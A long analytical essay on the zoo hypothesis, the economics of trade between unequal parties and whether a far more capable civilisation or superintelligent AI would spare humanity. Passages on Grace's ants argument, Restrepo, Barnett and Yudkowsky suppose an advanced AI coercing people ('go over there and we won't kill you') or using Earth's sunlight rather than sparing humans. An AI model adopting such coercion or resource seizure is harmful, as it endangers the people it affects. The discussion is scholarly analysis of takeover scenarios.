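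The more capable civilisation can do better still by watching first and making contact later, once little independent development is left to see. That would bring in all 100 units, or 90 after subtracting 10 for the watching and the contact. The reverse order would not work, because after making contact it could no longer watch the other civilisation develop without outside influence. Immediate contact beats this plan only if it destroys fewer than 5 units.

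The risk of waiting is that the young civilisation might destroy itself before anyone contacts it. If the civilisation has an even chance of surviving, the plan is worth 75 plus half of the 15 that later contact would add, or 82.5. Immediate contact is then better if it destroys fewer than 12.5 units. An impatient observer would also discount what it had to wait for, although Lane thinks very long-lived beings would be patient.

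### Reasons for staying hidden

*The Zoo Hypothesis* (Ball, 1973) gives the best-known account of why an advanced civilisation might keep its distance. It proposed that extraterrestrials have set us aside as part of "a wilderness area or zoo." Wilderness is the better comparison, since zoo animals can see their visitors. Ball predicted that we shall never find the extraterrestrials, because they do not want us to and have the technology to make sure of it (reproduced in Nielsen, 2015, *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*).

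Nielsen also shows what investigators could learn by watching over time. His imaginary investigators visit in 1962 and again about fifty years later. The second time, they find that computers have spread from a few institutions to almost everything, and that people have done remarkably little about the dangers that could end their civilisation. Neither visit alone would have shown how much faster computing had developed than the response to those dangers. If the first investigators had introduced themselves, the second group would have been studying the effects of that contact.

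Kuiper and Morris (1977), in *Searching for Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, thought that the Galaxy was probably either almost empty of technological civilisations or extensively colonised, because ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in a small fraction of its age. If it is colonised, the colonisers must have a reason for leaving us alone. Ball quotes their suggestion that complete contact, which would open the superior civilisation's store of knowledge to us, "would abort [our] further development". Ball agreed, and preferred doing research to being a perpetual pupil.

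Ball's complaint is about what we would lose, but the advanced party would lose something too if it values what we might have discovered. Michaud (2015) reports in *The Prime Directive* that the astronomer Robert Rood argued that new ideas are the only thing we could offer, and that intervention would stop us developing them. In *Inflation-Theory Implications for Extraterrestrial Visitation*, Deardorff, Haisch and colleagues (2005) likewise suggest that advanced civilisations may prefer learning from "uncontaminated species" to talking to them. They are trying to explain why the visitors they believe are behind some UFO reports would be so furtive, but the preference makes sense whether or not visitors are behind those reports.

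Japan's history offers a partial test of how much contact would destroy. For more than two centuries its rulers tightly restricted dealings with foreigners, and Japanese mathematicians developed their own tradition, called wasan. Seki Takakazu wrote about determinants in 1683, ten years before Leibniz did in Europe. American warships forced the country to open in the 1850s, the government adopted Western mathematics for its schools in 1872, and wasan soon died out. Nobody can know what it would have produced next. But contact also brought very good Japanese scientists into the tradition shared by other countries. In 1935 Hideki Yukawa, working in the physics that had come from abroad, predicted a new kind of particle, for which he later won a Nobel Prize.

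Kuiper and Morris's worry is more convincing for a large gap in knowledge than for a small one. A Japanese student in 1900 could reach the frontier of Western physics in a few years, but a human student of a science a million years old might never reach its frontier. If the gap is too large, however, the danger may shrink again. Ball doubted that the most advanced civilisations would destroy our culture, because real cultural interaction requires two parties that can exchange ideas. By the same reasoning, they could not end our research by teaching us everything if we could not understand the lessons. The loss would be greatest with a gap between these extremes, where we could understand the answers but had no hope of going beyond them.

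Contact might discourage us even if we understood nothing. *A Solution to the Fermi Paradox* predicts that open contact with far superior beings would leave people, especially scientists, feeling "worthless and stupid". This is guesswork about psychology. Chess players did not give up when computers began to beat them, but most chess players want to beat other people, while scientists usually want to find out something that nobody knows.

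In 1987 Martyn Fogg extended the zoo hypothesis into the interdict hypothesis. He supposed that civilisations had filled the Galaxy before the Earth formed, and that they then placed planets with life off limits because knowledge was the main thing those planets could still offer them. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, describes the ban as for the civilisations' sake as well as ours. Fogg's version explains how Earth could have stayed untouched for billions of years, long before there was any human culture to protect, but it requires the ban to have held for all that time.

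Lane's explanation does not depend on kindness towards us. Lane argues that any civilisation will want to survive and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. Bulk materials are impractical to haul between stars, so the resource worth having from us is information. Lane imagines a civilisation's policy being settled by an argument between Defenders, who care most about survival, and Explorers, who are curious. The Defenders would veto any signal that might reveal where they live. The Explorers would accept secrecy because people who knew about the probes might obstruct them, demand knowledge in return or develop in a less distinctive way.

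Lane thinks that probes travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light could spread from near the centre of the Galaxy to its edge in about five million years. By his count, 50 initial probes that each build ten more could cover the disc in three rounds of copying, with each probe watching everything within 100 light years of it. But three rounds would yield only about 55,000 probes, and even a completely flat disc of that size would need 250,000. One or two more rounds would be enough and would not change the timescale much.

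Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, repeats the prediction that an advanced civilisation would eliminate potential rivals early. In Lane's account, the probes would study us for as long as that was safe, then destroy us if we became too dangerous. Our value as a source of information would delay the attack only until the risk outweighed it. Whether fear would lead such a civilisation to strike first is a separate question, but in this scenario it would be interested in us and still treat us badly.

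Lane's argument is strongest on secrecy, since a civilisation that has revealed its location cannot take the information back. It is weaker as a prediction about every advanced civilisation. Lane sets ultimate goals aside, arguing that they are unlikely to affect us unless they expressly concern less advanced civilisations. That is a large exception, since a civilisation of missionaries would have the same reasons as any other to survive and gather information, but would still want to talk to us.

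### One dissenter is enough

The missionaries are a problem for the zoo hypothesis as well, because a single message would end the experiment. Suppose each civilisation aware of us has a 99 per cent chance of keeping quiet, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep quiet is about 37 per cent if there are a hundred, and about 1 in 23,000 if there are a thousand.

Civilisations might not decide independently, of course. In 2011 T. W. Hair suggested that the first one in the Galaxy might have it to itself for up to 300 million years, and so be able to pass its customs on to all its successors. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, objected that a head start is useless if the message arrives too late. Let T be the time between the appearance of one civilisation and the next, D the distance between them and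 c, from here on, the speed of light. Forgan calculated

H = (cT)² − D²

If H is positive, the older civilisation can get a signal to the younger one before the younger one can receive signals, and so before it has formed its own customs about contact. If H is negative, its signal arrives too late, and the chain of culture breaks. This happens, for example, when two civilisations arise 10,000 years apart in time and 30,000 light years apart in space.

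Forgan first tried this in a simple model. He scattered between 100 and 10,000 civilisations at random around a ring, 7 to 9 kiloparsecs from the centre of the Galaxy (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years), and drew their arrival times from a bell curve. He ran each of five versions 10,000 times. H kept switching between positive and negative, so the chain broke repeatedly. He then ran a more realistic simulation 30 times, with stars of suitable ages and compositions. Even when he made complex life rare, the chain broke at least once in every run.

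However, the units seem to be wrong. Forgan takes an H of 2,000 to mean that the older civilisation can send signals for about 50 million years before the younger one can receive them. But the square root of 2,000 is about 45, and light crosses 45 kiloparsecs in about 150,000 years. If the simulations contain the same error, they make light about 300 times too slow and break the chain far too often.

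At its real speed, light would take 59,000 years to cross the simple model's ring at its widest, so a link could break only between civilisations that arise within that time of each other. With arrival times spread as widely as in Forgan's first three versions, a Galaxy of 100 civilisations would have only about a one-in-sixteen chance of containing a broken link. A Galaxy of 1,000 would have about six broken links, and one of 10,000 would have about 600. Forgan's objection therefore holds only for a crowded Galaxy.

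In 2016 Forgan asked how many separate groups would form. This time he gave civilisations limited lifetimes and put them between 6 and 10 kiloparsecs from the galactic centre. The earliest civilisation led a group made up of every civilisation its signals could reach in time. The earliest one left out then started another group, and so on. He averaged the results of 30 runs for each set of values.

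When civilisations lasted 100,000 years and their arrival times had a standard deviation of 100 million years, each formed its own group unless there were more than about 300 of them. When the standard deviation was only a million years and there were more than 1,000 civilisations, the number of groups fell to about three. With 500 civilisations, a single "Galactic Club" needed average lifetimes above roughly 250,000 years. Forgan concluded with a stricter condition, that all civilisations must last much longer than a million years and arise close together in time. One very old civilisation was not enough to unite the rest. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) also names the finite speed of light as a difficulty for any coordinated policy of avoiding contact.

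Neither of Forgan's simulations models what the groups decide. Forgan points out that separate groups might later reach an agreement, or one might impose its policy on the others. He adds that we might live in the territory of a group that avoids contact. Separate groups could also arrive at the same policy without hearing from each other. If watching scores 75 and contact 45 for one civilisation, watching may also score higher for its neighbour, and neither would need a treaty to choose it. But the neighbour's scores could easily be different, particularly if it already has plenty of cases to study or enjoys company.

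Lane also replies that only one advanced civilisation would be active in any region at a time, and that any successor would have the same motives. This avoids the need for a treaty by assuming a monopoly, but the missionaries are again a problem for the claim that motives would stay the same.

A dissenter's greeting would also have to reach the Earth while we were listening, or we would miss it. We have been listening only since 1960, and only to a small part of the sky at any moment, so a greeting that passed the Earth in 1700 would have broken the rule against contact without our ever finding out. Settlers would be harder to miss, even if they had come a hundred million years ago.

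### Uncontacted peoples in Peru

Some governments already try to leave other societies alone. Peru's policy has been to avoid contact with isolated peoples in its part of the Amazon and to keep outsiders off their reserves. These peoples are as intelligent as anyone else, but they lack modern technology and, more urgently, immunity to common diseases. Epidemics killed around half of Peru's Nahua people within a few years of their contact with loggers in 1984.

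Michaud, a former American diplomat, describes how the policy was working in 2015. Tour operators were selling "human safaris" to see one isolated group. Some of its members stood on the river bank in full view, and one anthropologist thought they were trying to interact with people on the river. Others had shot arrows at Peruvians, and a raid on a village for supplies had left two villagers dead. The government planned to add patrols and to make contact only if the group showed it wanted to talk. Two anthropologists argued in the journal *Science* that well-planned contact could be quite safe, while others called that idea dangerous and misleading.

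Peru's policy on contact shows that a more powerful party can stay away from people it finds interesting. Anthropologists would learn a great deal by moving in, but the policy forbids it. It exists to protect the people in the reserves, not to preserve them as a source of data. Someone who followed it purely for the sake of knowledge would count an epidemic as a loss only as far as it spoiled the research.

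The policy is also poorly enforced, even though it covers one country with one government and a police force. The isolated group knows that other people exist because it sees their boats. If a ban on contacting the Earth were enforced as poorly, we should have seen the equivalent of a boat by now. Advanced civilisations may be much better than Peru at enforcing their rules, but the zoo hypothesis needs them to be almost perfect at it.

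### The zoo hypothesis or nothing

The planetary scientist Ian Crawford and the astrobiologist Dirk Schulze-Makuch argued in *Nature Astronomy* in 2024 that there are only two good explanations for why we see no one. Either technological civilisations are extremely rare or absent, or they are hiding from us. In interviews for *After all of this time searching for aliens* (Williams 2024), Crawford said it was more likely that nobody is there, while Schulze-Makuch favoured the zoo hypothesis, that they are hiding. Schulze-Makuch could not believe that humanity is nearly unique, and he gave some weight to UFO reports, though he called that speculative.

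In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, Crawford (2026) supposes that one technological civilisation arises in the Galaxy each year and lasts a thousand years. Only about 1,000 would exist now, which could explain why our radio searches have found nothing. But about ten billion would have existed since the Galaxy formed, roughly one for every ten stars. It would be odd if none of them had ever taken over the Earth, yet our evolutionary history shows that none did.

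Crawford does not think the zoo hypothesis can explain the lack of contact in such a crowded Galaxy, because there is no reason to expect so many civilisations to keep the same rules. He concludes that civilisations have probably always been rare. This is the dissenter objection again, and it is strongest here because there are ten billion chances for somebody to break the rule.

The choice between "zoo" and "nothing" seems to leave out indifference. Crawford presumably dismisses it because a civilisation with no interest in us would not bother to hide, so we should have noticed its activities. That argument works if advanced civilisations spread widely or build on a huge scale. Lane expects them to do neither, because efficient technology would reduce their need for energy and because colonies would make them easier to find. A few such civilisations could ignore us and still be invisible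 to our telescopes.

*Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) shows how easily one can read a motive into being left alone. In one run of its simulation, a small civilisation survived beside another that dominated the Galaxy. By the paper's own account, the large civilisation stopped expanding because its planets had used up their colonisation attempts, had no planets within reach or had only unsuitable ones nearby. None of these reasons involves protecting the small civilisation or lacking interest in it, yet the paper describes the large one as lacking interest in taking over the small one and takes the result as support for the zoo hypothesis.

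The zoo hypothesis is difficult to test because Ball's version predicts that we will find nothing, which is also what we would find if the Galaxy were empty. Crawford suggests looking for debris, which even a civilisation trying to stay hidden might be unable to conceal. Any civilisation that works in space will produce debris, and the pressure of starlight will push the smallest specks into interstellar space. Some of these "Arkhipov particles", named after the scientist who proposed the idea, might have ended up in the Moon's soil. Finding specks of unusual alloy there would show that spacefaring civilisations had existed, but not whether any of them had taken an interest in us.

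Crawford also suggests finding out how common rich biospheres are. If many planets have complex life and none shows any sign of technology, perhaps somebody is hiding the technology, or perhaps, as Crawford acknowledges, complex life hardly ever develops it.

Schulze-Makuch is more hopeful because he expects the keepers to make mistakes. He thinks the keepers will find it harder to hide their spacecraft as our instruments improve, and that we should eventually see their home planets. He has bet Crawford a bottle of whisky that we may have some proof within 15 years. A zoo hypothesis with fallible keepers is better than Ball's, because a long and thorough search that found nothing would count against it.

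### Interest and indifference look alike from here

Ball lists ten possible answers to the question of where everybody is. The fifth is that other civilisations know about us and do not care, and the sixth is that a few of their scientists are discreetly studying us. We would hear nothing from them in either case.

Suppose we knew that an advanced civilisation was aware of us, and thought it equally likely to be interested or indifferent. If every interested civilisation would stay hidden, silence would not change those odds. If three in ten interested civilisations would have made themselves known by now, silence would raise the chance of indifference from 50 to 59 per cent. For silence to raise it to 90 per cent, about eight in nine would have to have made contact by now. The contact rule gives a reason to think that many interested civilisations would stay hidden, at least while our future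 still has more to teach them than a conversation would.

Other discoveries could be stronger evidence. An old probe on the Moon with its cameras pointed at the Earth would show that somebody had once found us worth watching. Large structures around nearby stars, built by a civilisation that had not tried to hide them and had never sent us a message, would support Kaku and Tyson's view better than anything they have now.

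## Whether there is anything to trade besides knowledge

Kaku thought visitors would stay away because we have nothing to offer them. Knowledge is only one of the things people offer each other, and premise 2 covers the rest. If a more capable civilisation can satisfy its other wants more easily at home, then w, the gain from contact apart from knowledge, is close to zero.

Premise 2 is probably right for goods that have to travel between stars. Accelerating one kilogram to a tenth of the speed of light takes about 125 million kilowatt-hours. At ordinary electricity prices that is more than ten million dollars, far more than a kilogram of gold is worth, and the ship still has to slow down. The premise is harder to defend for work that somebody has to do on site, and hardest when the two parties share a planet, as we do with ants and would with an advanced AI.

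### Why people do not trade with ants

In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023), who studies the future of AI, asked why we don't. Her title is a stock reply to people who hope that an advanced AI will trade with us instead of killing us. The reasoning is that ants have nothing we want, and that if they did, we could just take it.

Grace thinks ants could do plenty of useful work that people could trade for. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, look for leaks inside walls, carry glue into cracks, or dig a tunnel for a pipe so that nobody has to dig up the garden. Farmers have used them to control pests since about AD 400. Nobody can take most of these services by force, because killing the ants yields only some soil and a little food.

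She also estimates their wages. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar. Foragers usually collect more than they eat, so Grace guesses that hiring them might take $5 a day. She bases her estimate of their work on meat ants, whose colonies take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony strips a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll, so the ants could clean the floor for about $5 a day. The same money would pay a human cleaner earning $35 an hour for less than nine minutes.

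These figures are not quite consistent, but the discrepancy strengthens Grace's argument. A million ants would eat 2 kilograms a day, while the colony in the example carries off only 70 grams. If 70 grams is enough to feed that colony, it has about 35,000 ants, and hiring them would cost less than 20 cents.

Ants will clear up crumbs for nothing if nobody stops them. A cafeteria manager would give them something in return for coming after closing time, keeping out of the sugar and leaving by morning. Grace argues that we don't make such trades because we cannot tell ants what we want or what we would give for it, and an ant may be unable to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. Even a very simple deal would benefit both sides. If the ants all left the house, we could put a plate of honey in the garden for them instead of buying poison.

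Honey-hunters in northern Mozambique have a similar deal with a wild bird, the greater honeyguide, which is good at finding bees' nests but needs help to get into them. The hunters call the bird with a trill and a grunt, follow it to a nest, smoke out the bees, take the honey and leave the wax for the bird. In 2016 Claire Spottiswoode and her colleagues reported that the call roughly tripled the hunters' chance of finding a nest, compared with other sounds. The hunters are far more capable than the bird, but the two can work together using only one signal each.

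An advanced AI could talk to us, since we have language and it would know ours. It might have thoughts we could never follow, but Grace points out that it would not need them to say "go over there and we won't kill you". It is less clear who could accept such an offer for everybody. If an AI asked humanity to leave a valley, some people would refuse and a few might try to wreck what it built there. It could instead make deals with governments, firms or individuals, as people do, but it would have to put up with anyone who had not agreed.

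Grace concedes that AI may eventually be able to do everything people can, whereas ants can do many things that people can't, mostly because they are tiny. We would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. She sees no reason this must happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people might keep some niche jobs for a while. Even people with no useful skills can still trade by offering to move out of the way.

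### Comparative advantage

A party that is worse at making everything can still have something worth trading for. The economist David Ricardo made this point in 1817 with the example of England and Portugal trading cloth and wine. Each party should make the good in which it has a comparative advantage, meaning the one it can make by giving up less of other goods than its partner would.

Suppose that in an hour the strong party can make 100 maps or 100 meals, and the weak party can make 1 map or 2 meals. The strong party is far better at both, but in the time it takes to make a map, it could make only one meal, while the weak party could make two. Both can therefore gain by trading a map for anything between one and two meals. If they trade three meals for two maps, the weak party spends an hour and a half cooking and gets maps that would have taken it two hours to make. The strong party gives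 up two meals to make the maps and receives three.

The strong party has gained one meal, which it could have made in 36 seconds. If finding the weak party, agreeing on a price and collecting the food takes longer than that, the strong party will not trade. In the earlier condition, w is 36 seconds and c is the time needed to arrange the exchange.

| Price of one map | Strong party's gain on two maps | Weak party's gain on two maps |
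|---|---|---|
| 1 meal | nothing | 1 hour |
| 1.5 meals | 36 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 2 meals | 72 seconds | nothing |

In a competitive market, the price would probably be close to one meal a map. The economist Pascual Restrepo notes in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that a large enough trading partner makes both goods, and that its costs then set the price. If the strong party makes millions of maps and meals for itself, one small trader would not change what a map is worth to it. The weak party does very well at that price, because an hour's cooking now buys two maps instead of one. But the strong party gains almost nothing, so even a slight inconvenience would deter it from trading. If it acted as a single buyer, it could push the price up towards two meals a map, but it would then gain at most 72 seconds.

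Big orders help, because the parties have to agree on the terms only once. An order of 3,000 meals for 2,000 maps would save the strong party ten hours. But if the strong party could make 100 million maps or meals an hour, the same order would save it only 36 milliseconds, and the weak party would still have to cook for 1,500 hours.

### What happened to the horses

The arithmetic so far leaves out the cost of keeping the weak party alive. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* (2025) adds it with the example of a farmer who has a horse, a tractor and three acres to plough each day. In a day, the horse can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles, and the tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing because it gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage for each acre it ploughs, while the tractor gives up 10. If the horse ploughs one of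 the three acres, the tractor has time to haul another 10 ton-miles. The farmer should keep the horse only if those 10 ton-miles earn more than the horse costs to keep.

For a long time horses passed this test easily, even as machines improved. A horse could pull about fifty times as much on a canal as on a road. The railway cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one in about three years, but people and goods still needed horses to get to and from the stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

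The internal combustion engine eventually replaced horses at nearly everything. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark says that all of them could have kept their jobs at some wage, but that this wage "did not pay for their feed" (reprinted in The Geography of Transport Systems, *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*). The fall was even steeper in the United States, where farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 and fewer than 3 million by 1960, according to Olmstead and Rhode (2001) in *Reshaping the Landscape*.

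The cost of feed cannot be the whole explanation, because feed got cheaper as tractors spread. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. Horses also need stables, vets and a lot of attention. By 1944, American farmers spent 760 million fewer hours a year looking after draft animals than they had around 1920.

Relatively few of the displaced horses went to slaughter before the late 1940s, although people who use this comparison often mention the glue factory. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered about 6 per cent. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor, partly out of attachment, and the population seems to have shrunk mainly because they did not replace the ones that died. The country had 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, but almost all were kept for recreation rather than for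 the value of their work.

### Wages when machines can do all the work

Canals and railways left plenty of work that only horses could do, and AI may likewise leave work that only people can do. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average wages even if workers' share of national income kept falling. In the United States, that share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019.

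*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models how AI affects workers' wages and their share of income. Let σ measure how easily AI can replace labour, and let α be the share of income that goes to physical capital, such as buildings. In the model, more AI reduces workers' share of income if σ is above 1, but it reduces their wages only if σ is above 1/α, which is 3 if α is a third. For a machine that can do everything a worker can, σ is in effect infinite. In the model from *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025), human wages fall to zero in the long run as the stock of such machines grows.

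Restrepo also assumes that machines can do all work, but finds that wages stay above zero. The machines need computing power, and whatever they use on one job is not available for another. A worker is therefore worth the computing power they save. If a machine could do the job for a dollar an hour, nobody would pay a person two. Some jobs may stay with people because the machines are needed for more important work, such as mastering fusion energy or defending the Earth against asteroids. Fortune (2026) summarised this by saying that most jobs are not important enough to bother replacing. Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, treat Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the case for trading with ants, because even a superintelligence has to give up one thing to do another.

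Restrepo even finds that total wages would be at least as high as before. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, work as they used to and earn their old wages. Workers' share of the economy would still shrink to almost nothing. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing power could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, against at most 10^18 for a human brain. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10^26 of the total. In that future, Restrepo writes, "we would not be missed" if half of us stopped working, whereas today the economy would collapse.

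Restrepo acknowledges that the argument about the zone works only if no resources besides skill and computing power are scarce. A zone without AI would still have to compete with the rest of the economy for land and energy. He expects AI to increase the supply of both, which would limit the damage.

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is less hopeful. In his model, output depends on labour, capital and land, and the supply of land is fixed. If the workforce (including machines) and the capital stock both grow by a factor of s while technology stays the same, wages fall by a factor of s^c, where c is land's share of income. A millionfold expansion would therefore cut wages to about a quarter of their old level if c is a tenth, and to about a sixteenth if c is a fifth.

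Better technology raises wages, and Barnett thinks it may outweigh the shortage of land for many years. But even 1 per cent growth a year would make the economy 10^129 times as productive after 30,000 years, which is hard to believe. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. In a purely human economy, wages cannot stay below that level for long, because workers starve and the survivors become scarce enough to earn more. But if machines can do the same work on less energy than a person needs, wages can stay below subsistence level.

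As Barnett points out, people would not necessarily starve, because they could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people own land and shares, and can live off them for as long as the more capable party respects their ownership.

### Whether we could pay for our sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), considers an extreme case of the shortage of land and energy. He is answering people who think a superintelligence would leave us alone because the Solar System has so much else in it. He imagines that it surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap for the Earth, it would give up about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light. He compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault has no reason to hand over just because he can easily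 afford it.

The $77 is for a gap that follows the Earth. A rigid shell would need a slot all the way around the Earth's orbit, which would let out about one part in 23,000 of the Sun's light, or $7 million on Arnault's scale. Separate collectors that turned edge-on before they shaded the Earth would bring that back down to about $77.

We might offer the superintelligence our work in exchange for sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to get the $77 by selling Arnault an Oreo. Arnault would have to value the biscuit at more than $77 and be unable to find a cheaper one. We would have to produce more from our sunlight, by the superintelligence's standards, than it could produce from the same light. Yudkowsky thinks that would be rather odd, which seems right.

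The same problem can arise between the map-maker and the cook. If the strong party buys all the meals the weak party makes in an eight-hour day, at three meals for two maps, it gains about five meals. If it could get six meals a day from the weak party's land, after allowing for its own work, it would gain more by using the land than by trading.

Horses lost a great deal of land in this way. A British farmer calculated that each horse ate the produce of five acres, which could have fed six to eight people, according to the transport magazine Access (2007). Olmstead and Rhode estimate that the American cropland used to feed horses and mules fell from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960. Farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people.

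Yudkowsky says he is refuting only the argument from the size of the Solar System. A superintelligence that wanted us alive could keep us alive with very few of its resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion of us need 800 gigawatts, which is less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing our food takes a good deal more. The argument about trade does not settle whether a superintelligence would want us alive, which depends on its goals.

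*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) accepts Yudkowsky's conclusions but corrects the economics. In Ricardo's model, each country can refuse to trade and live on what it makes for itself, so it trades only if this leaves it no worse off. Horses never had that choice, so the theory does not apply to them and they are no evidence against it. In a version the essay attributes to an imaginary evil Ricardo, the dictator of England conquers Portugal and orders everybody there to make wine. The dictator should still divide the work efficiently between the two countries. But the Portuguese can no longer choose to be left alone. They must obey or die, so whether they benefit depends entirely on the dictator.

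The same correction applies to Yudkowsky's example of Europeans in the Americas. Ricardo's model implies that Europeans could have become richer by trading peacefully and leaving people their land, but it does not rule out that they could have become richer still by taking the land, the labour or both.

Taking things by force also uses up resources, which is one reason strong countries usually trade with weak ones. Costa Rica, for example, has had no army since 1948 and still sells its coffee. A selfish conqueror would compare the gain from trade with the value of what it could seize, minus what it would lose in seizing it. War between rivals of similar strength is ruinous, so trade is usually the better choice. But as the gap in power grows, seizing things gets easier, and trade may save the stronger party only milliseconds. The weaker party might still be safe if several strong parties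 had laws protecting property and worried about how a robbery would affect their dealings with one another. Its safety would then depend on those laws, which might protect it even if it sold nothing.

Kaku's claim that "we have nothing to offer them" is false as stated, since we could at least offer to move out of their way. But that would not secure our survival. A stronger civilisation would give us no more for moving than it would use up in forcing us out, just as employers in Restrepo's model pay a worker no more than a machine to do the same work would cost. If it could force us out with almost no effort, it would offer us almost nothing, and it might later want the place we had moved to.

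## Testing the comparison with animals

Builders clear ants off a site without offering them anything in return. If a more capable civilisation could clear us away as easily, perhaps we should expect the same treatment, but that depends on whether we resemble ants in the ways that matter. The comparison with ants is supposed to show that such a civilisation would not talk to us, would take no interest in us and would feel free to crush us. A difference between ants and people may undermine one of these conclusions without affecting the others.

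### An ant that could ask

Stanley Kubrick thought he would spare an ant that wrote to him in the sand. The physicist Philip Morrison, an early advocate of listening for signals from other stars, used a similar example, which Freitas quotes. Morrison imagined looking through a microscope at bacteria that had lined up like a college band to spell out a request not to put iodine on the plate, because they wanted to talk. He said his first inclination would not be to sterilise them.

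Both men change one feature of the source and keep the rest. Morrison's bacteria are still tiny, common and at his mercy, but they can make a request, and he thinks he would listen. If he is right, the gap in power does not explain why people kill bacteria without a second thought. Humans can make requests too, which counts against all three conclusions. But the evidence is thin, because it is only two people's guesses about how they would behave in a situation nobody has faced.

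Freitas objected that bacteria could not write, as he had objected to Kubrick's ant. Our attempts to communicate might look to a far greater mind like a minor infection, to be cleared with antibiotics. He accepted that such a mind might recognise a conscious one, but saw no guarantee that we could "yell loudly enough for them to notice us." The writer John Macvey, whom Freitas also quotes, made a different objection: "when applying pesticide who notices the single 'friendly' ant?"

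The problem Macvey raises is attention. Freitas's ant, which bites Kubrick in the rhythm of pi, needs 39 bites to get through the first ten digits. If each group of bites could be any number from one to nine, the chance of matching all ten digits by luck is about one in 3.5 billion, so anybody who counted would be convinced that the pattern was deliberate. But Kubrick would not count, because he has more important things to do. A civilisation with machines to do its counting might not mind the task. Radio astronomers already use software to search their recordings for patterns that nobody would have the patience to find by eye.

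Recognition is harder, but people have managed it even with insects. In the 1940s the zoologist Karl von Frisch worked out that a honeybee returning from a good patch of flowers dances to tell the others where it is. The angle of the dance gives the direction relative to the Sun, and its length gives the distance. A bee has about a million nerve cells, against our 86 billion, and the bees were not trying to communicate with him. But von Frisch had been studying bees for decades, and somebody spraying an orchard would have noticed nothing. Language therefore does little to attract the attention of a civilisation that is not looking, but it has much more effect on what happens once that civilisation looks. Even a small vocabulary would be enough for the sort of deal that Grace wanted to make with ants.

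### A difference of degree or of kind

Kubrick expected a gap too wide for any communication. He told Playboy (1968) that very old beings would seem like gods to younger races, just as a man would to an ant that somehow understood he existed. The physicist David Deutsch thinks there can be no such gap. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, which *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes, he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees's speculation that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

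Deutsch argues that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. A computer is universal, meaning that with enough time and memory it can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, and Deutsch holds that brains are universal too. If our brains instead lack something that no machine could make up for, then according to Deutsch, Rees is in effect claiming that the world cannot be explained, which is no better than appealing to the supernatural. Deutsch concludes that people can understand anything that anyone can. If he is right, comparing us to ants is a poor analogy, because we have crossed a threshold that ants have not, and there is no further threshold for another civilisation to have crossed.

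The first half of the argument has trouble with very long explanations. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for sixty years would read about 2.6 billion words. If the shortest explanation of something ran to 100 billion words, nobody would live long enough to finish it. Forty people could share the reading, as about a hundred mathematicians shared the work of classifying the finite simple groups, in a proof of more than 10,000 pages. But the forty would understand the explanation only collectively, not individually.

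In a discussion of Deutsch's passages in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, one reader objects that a person with an endless notebook and endless time could work out the value of an enormous function step by step and still have no idea what the result meant. A defender replies that Deutsch never equated understanding with computing. But the proof that computers are universal is about computing, so if understanding is something more, the proof does not show that human understanding is universal.

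The second half of the argument does not justify the step from "we cannot explain it" to "nobody can". Chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, but that does not make it supernatural. Deutsch would say that there is only one threshold and chimpanzees never crossed it. But he presents this partly as a guess. He grants that there could conceivably be other levels between a thinking machine and a universal explainer, but he knows of no good argument for them and "tentatively" assumes that there are none. He gives even less reason to rule out a level above ours. Rees cannot prove his case either, because if he could give a clear example of an idea beyond human understanding, a human could state it. Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?* reports that Rees admires the book but rejects its central claim.

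In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which is something more than that. He doubted that a dog's mind run at high speed would arrive at any human insight, even after living through a thousand years. Deutsch could agree about the dog, but he and Rees disagree about whether humans are in the dog's position relative to a more capable civilisation.

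A difference in speed alone could make conversation a nuisance for the faster mind. Vinge imagines a mind that thinks a million times faster than its human keepers. If we took a minute to answer its question, it would wait nearly two years of its own time. It could do other things while it waited, as people did when letters crossed the ocean by sail, but it would not ask us about anything urgent.

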